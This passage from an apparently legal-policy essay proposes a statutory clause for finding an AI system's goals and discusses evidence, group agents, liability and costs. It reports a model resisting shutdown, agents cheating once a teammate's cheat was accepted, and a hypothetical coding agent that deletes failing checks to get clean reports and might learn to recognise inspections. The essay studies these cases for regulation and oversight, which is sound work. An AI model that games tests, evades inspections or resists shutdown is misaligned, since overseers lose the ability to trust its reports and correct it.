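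The Code provides a useful template for access to such evidence. It says that evaluators should, where appropriate, have access to a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and information about its training data, and it gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for an evaluation. It also says that developers should record information before an incident, because by the time they notice one, the information is often scattered or overwritten. For the coding agent, these records would include the assignments it writes for its helpers.

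A finding about an AI system's goals should record how often the system acted towards an outcome, and under what conditions, because a simple yes or no would misrepresent many systems. In the shutdown tests by Schlatter and colleagues, Grok 4's resistance depended heavily on how the researchers worded the instruction to allow the shutdown, so recording only that the model has or lacks the goal of staying switched on would be misleading. With graded findings, lawmakers could set a lower threshold for an agent that controls a power station than for one that sorts holiday photos. Courts already make graded judgements when they distinguish purpose from recklessness.

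Findings can also go out of date when a developer retrains the model or gives it new tools, and its behaviour can change even without either. In Vaid's experiments, agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but nearly always did after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. A certificate based on tests of agents working alone would have been useless for predicting their behaviour in teams. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* deals with this by requiring developers to assess risks throughout a model's life. Its web edition from the Future of Life Institute lists possible triggers for a lighter round of tests, such as the passage of time, a new stage of development or wider user access.

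Groups of agents need separate treatment. Suppose one agent looks for the server where a company stores its test answers, a second requests a password and a third copies a file. None of their assignments mentions cheating, and an inspector who examined each agent alone might find nothing wrong. To test whether the group is pursuing the answers, the inspector could block the second agent and see whether another obtains the password in a different way. If so, the group shows the persistence that would count as evidence of a goal in a single agent. If the others carry on with their own tasks, the theft may have been an accidental result of how somebody divided the work.

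Finally, the rule should settle responsibility separately from where the goal came from. An experiment on how people assign blame shows what may happen otherwise. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked participants to read a story in which money disappears from hacked bank accounts, then rate from 0 to 100 how far the user and the AI had caused the loss.

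| What the AI chose | User's rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user asked it to hack the accounts | 82 | 62 |
| The means: the user only asked it to make money | 51 | 80 |
| The means and the goal | 48 | 78 |

The AI's choice of means made a large difference, but also letting it choose the goal had no significant further effect. When another version included the developer, participants rated the developer as highly causal too, and the user's rating fell but the AI's did not. These are ordinary people's reactions to a fictional case, and they don't establish what the law should be. But if jurors think alike, a statute that ties responsibility to whoever set the goal will rely on a distinction that makes almost no difference to them. They may also put much of the blame on the AI, which can't pay damages.

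Gervais and Nay would keep responsibility on humans, warning that each company involved could otherwise use the system's autonomy as an excuse. Reed and colleagues explain that it is also hard to pick just one company, because the developer knows the model's weaknesses and the customer knows how it will be used, but neither knows both. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user as the main responsible party but give the others duties based on what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. For the deleted checks, this means asking who knew the agent tended to do this and who could have locked the tests. Whether a human caused, chose or authorised the goal can be relevant to those questions but does not settle them.

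### An illustrative clause

A clause that meets these requirements might read:

> (1) An AI system has a goal to the extent that it reliably acts to bring about an outcome, and changes how it acts when the outcome requires it, regardless of who or what set the goal.
>
> (2) A finding that a system has a goal shall state the evidence, the other goals considered, how often and in what conditions the system pursued the goal, and whether it did so as a means to something else, so far as this is known. It shall compare the goal with the specified objective and any instructions.
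>
> (3) Systems that act together may have a goal as a group.
>
> (4) The provider shall review the finding after any significant change in the system, its tools or its conditions of use.
>
> (5) A finding does not by itself determine who is responsible for the system's actions.

Legislators could keep a law's definition of AI and use the clause wherever a duty depends on the goals a system pursues, such as a duty to test an agent before giving it access to live databases.

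Suppose an inspector tests the coding agent on 20 jobs, each with a bug it can't fix, and it deletes the failing check in 16 of them. She then gives it 20 similar jobs in which a second program restores any deleted check before the report appears, and she tells the agent this. This time it deletes the check in only one job. A habit of deleting whatever fails doesn't explain this well, because it would have led to similar numbers in both sets. Neither does a goal of producing working software, because none of the deletions repaired anything.

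She would find that the agent pursues clean reports, and does so in about 80% of cases where it cannot repair the software but can get a clean report by deleting a check. She would add that the specified objective was a reward for passing tests and that the instruction was to get the tests to pass. She might not know whether the agent wants the report for its own sake or as a means to its developer's approval, and the clause lets her leave this open. The finding would be weaker if the agent had suspected that the second set of jobs was a test, so she would want to repeat the experiment with the restored checks mentioned only in an ordinary technical file.

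The clause would also cover installing the library, a subgoal that the agent drops when the error messages disappear. Nobody would want a report on every such subgoal, since an agent may form hundreds in one night. A statute that used the clause would have to specify which goals must be reported, perhaps only those that persist across many jobs or involve getting around a restriction.

A thermostat is harder to classify. It makes up for an open window, so it seems to meet the first paragraph. But it fails Kenton and colleagues' test with the rewired heater, because it adjusts to the temperature but not to a change in the effect of its actions. An inspector could reasonably say it has a goal to a small extent.

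A clause about AI goals isn't defective just because it counts a thermostat as a borderline case, as long as the thermostat's owner doesn't have to hire an inspector. Counting it would have no legal effect in the EU, because an ordinary thermostat follows rules that people wrote and therefore isn't an AI system under the AI Act. Even if it were one, the finding would only need to state that its goal is the sensor reading somebody set.

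### What the clause would cost

For a complicated agent, the work would be extensive. The inspector's 40 jobs covered one goal in one kind of task, and somebody first had to suspect that goal. A provider that looks for the wrong goals may honestly report finding nothing. Even a correct finding might not predict what the agent will do in an unfamiliar setting, as Bellot and colleagues' medical example showed.

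Companies might also train their agents to pass the tests. If the coding agent earns a reward whenever it leaves the checks alone during an inspection, it may learn to recognise inspections. Evaluators would need to keep some tests secret and compare the results with logs from ordinary use. Those logs contain customers' code and sometimes their personal data, so the company would need a lawful way to share them.

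The law of intent creates another problem, because recklessness usually requires that a person was aware of a risk. A provider that discovers a harmful goal may therefore be in a worse legal position than one that never looked. Reason notes that the criminal penalties in the Sanders and Casar bill apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. If lawmakers adopt the clause without a duty to investigate, companies may decide it is safer not to know what goals their agents pursue. If lawmakers include that duty, small companies will find it much harder than large ones to pay for the tests.

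Disputes over findings would also slow court cases. The provider's expert could propose a different list of rival goals and run other experiments, and a judge would have to choose between the competing findings. This would make little sense when a customer only wants compensation for a broken payment system. The clause is most useful before a provider gives an agent new powers, or after an incident, when someone has to decide whether locking the test files will be enough.
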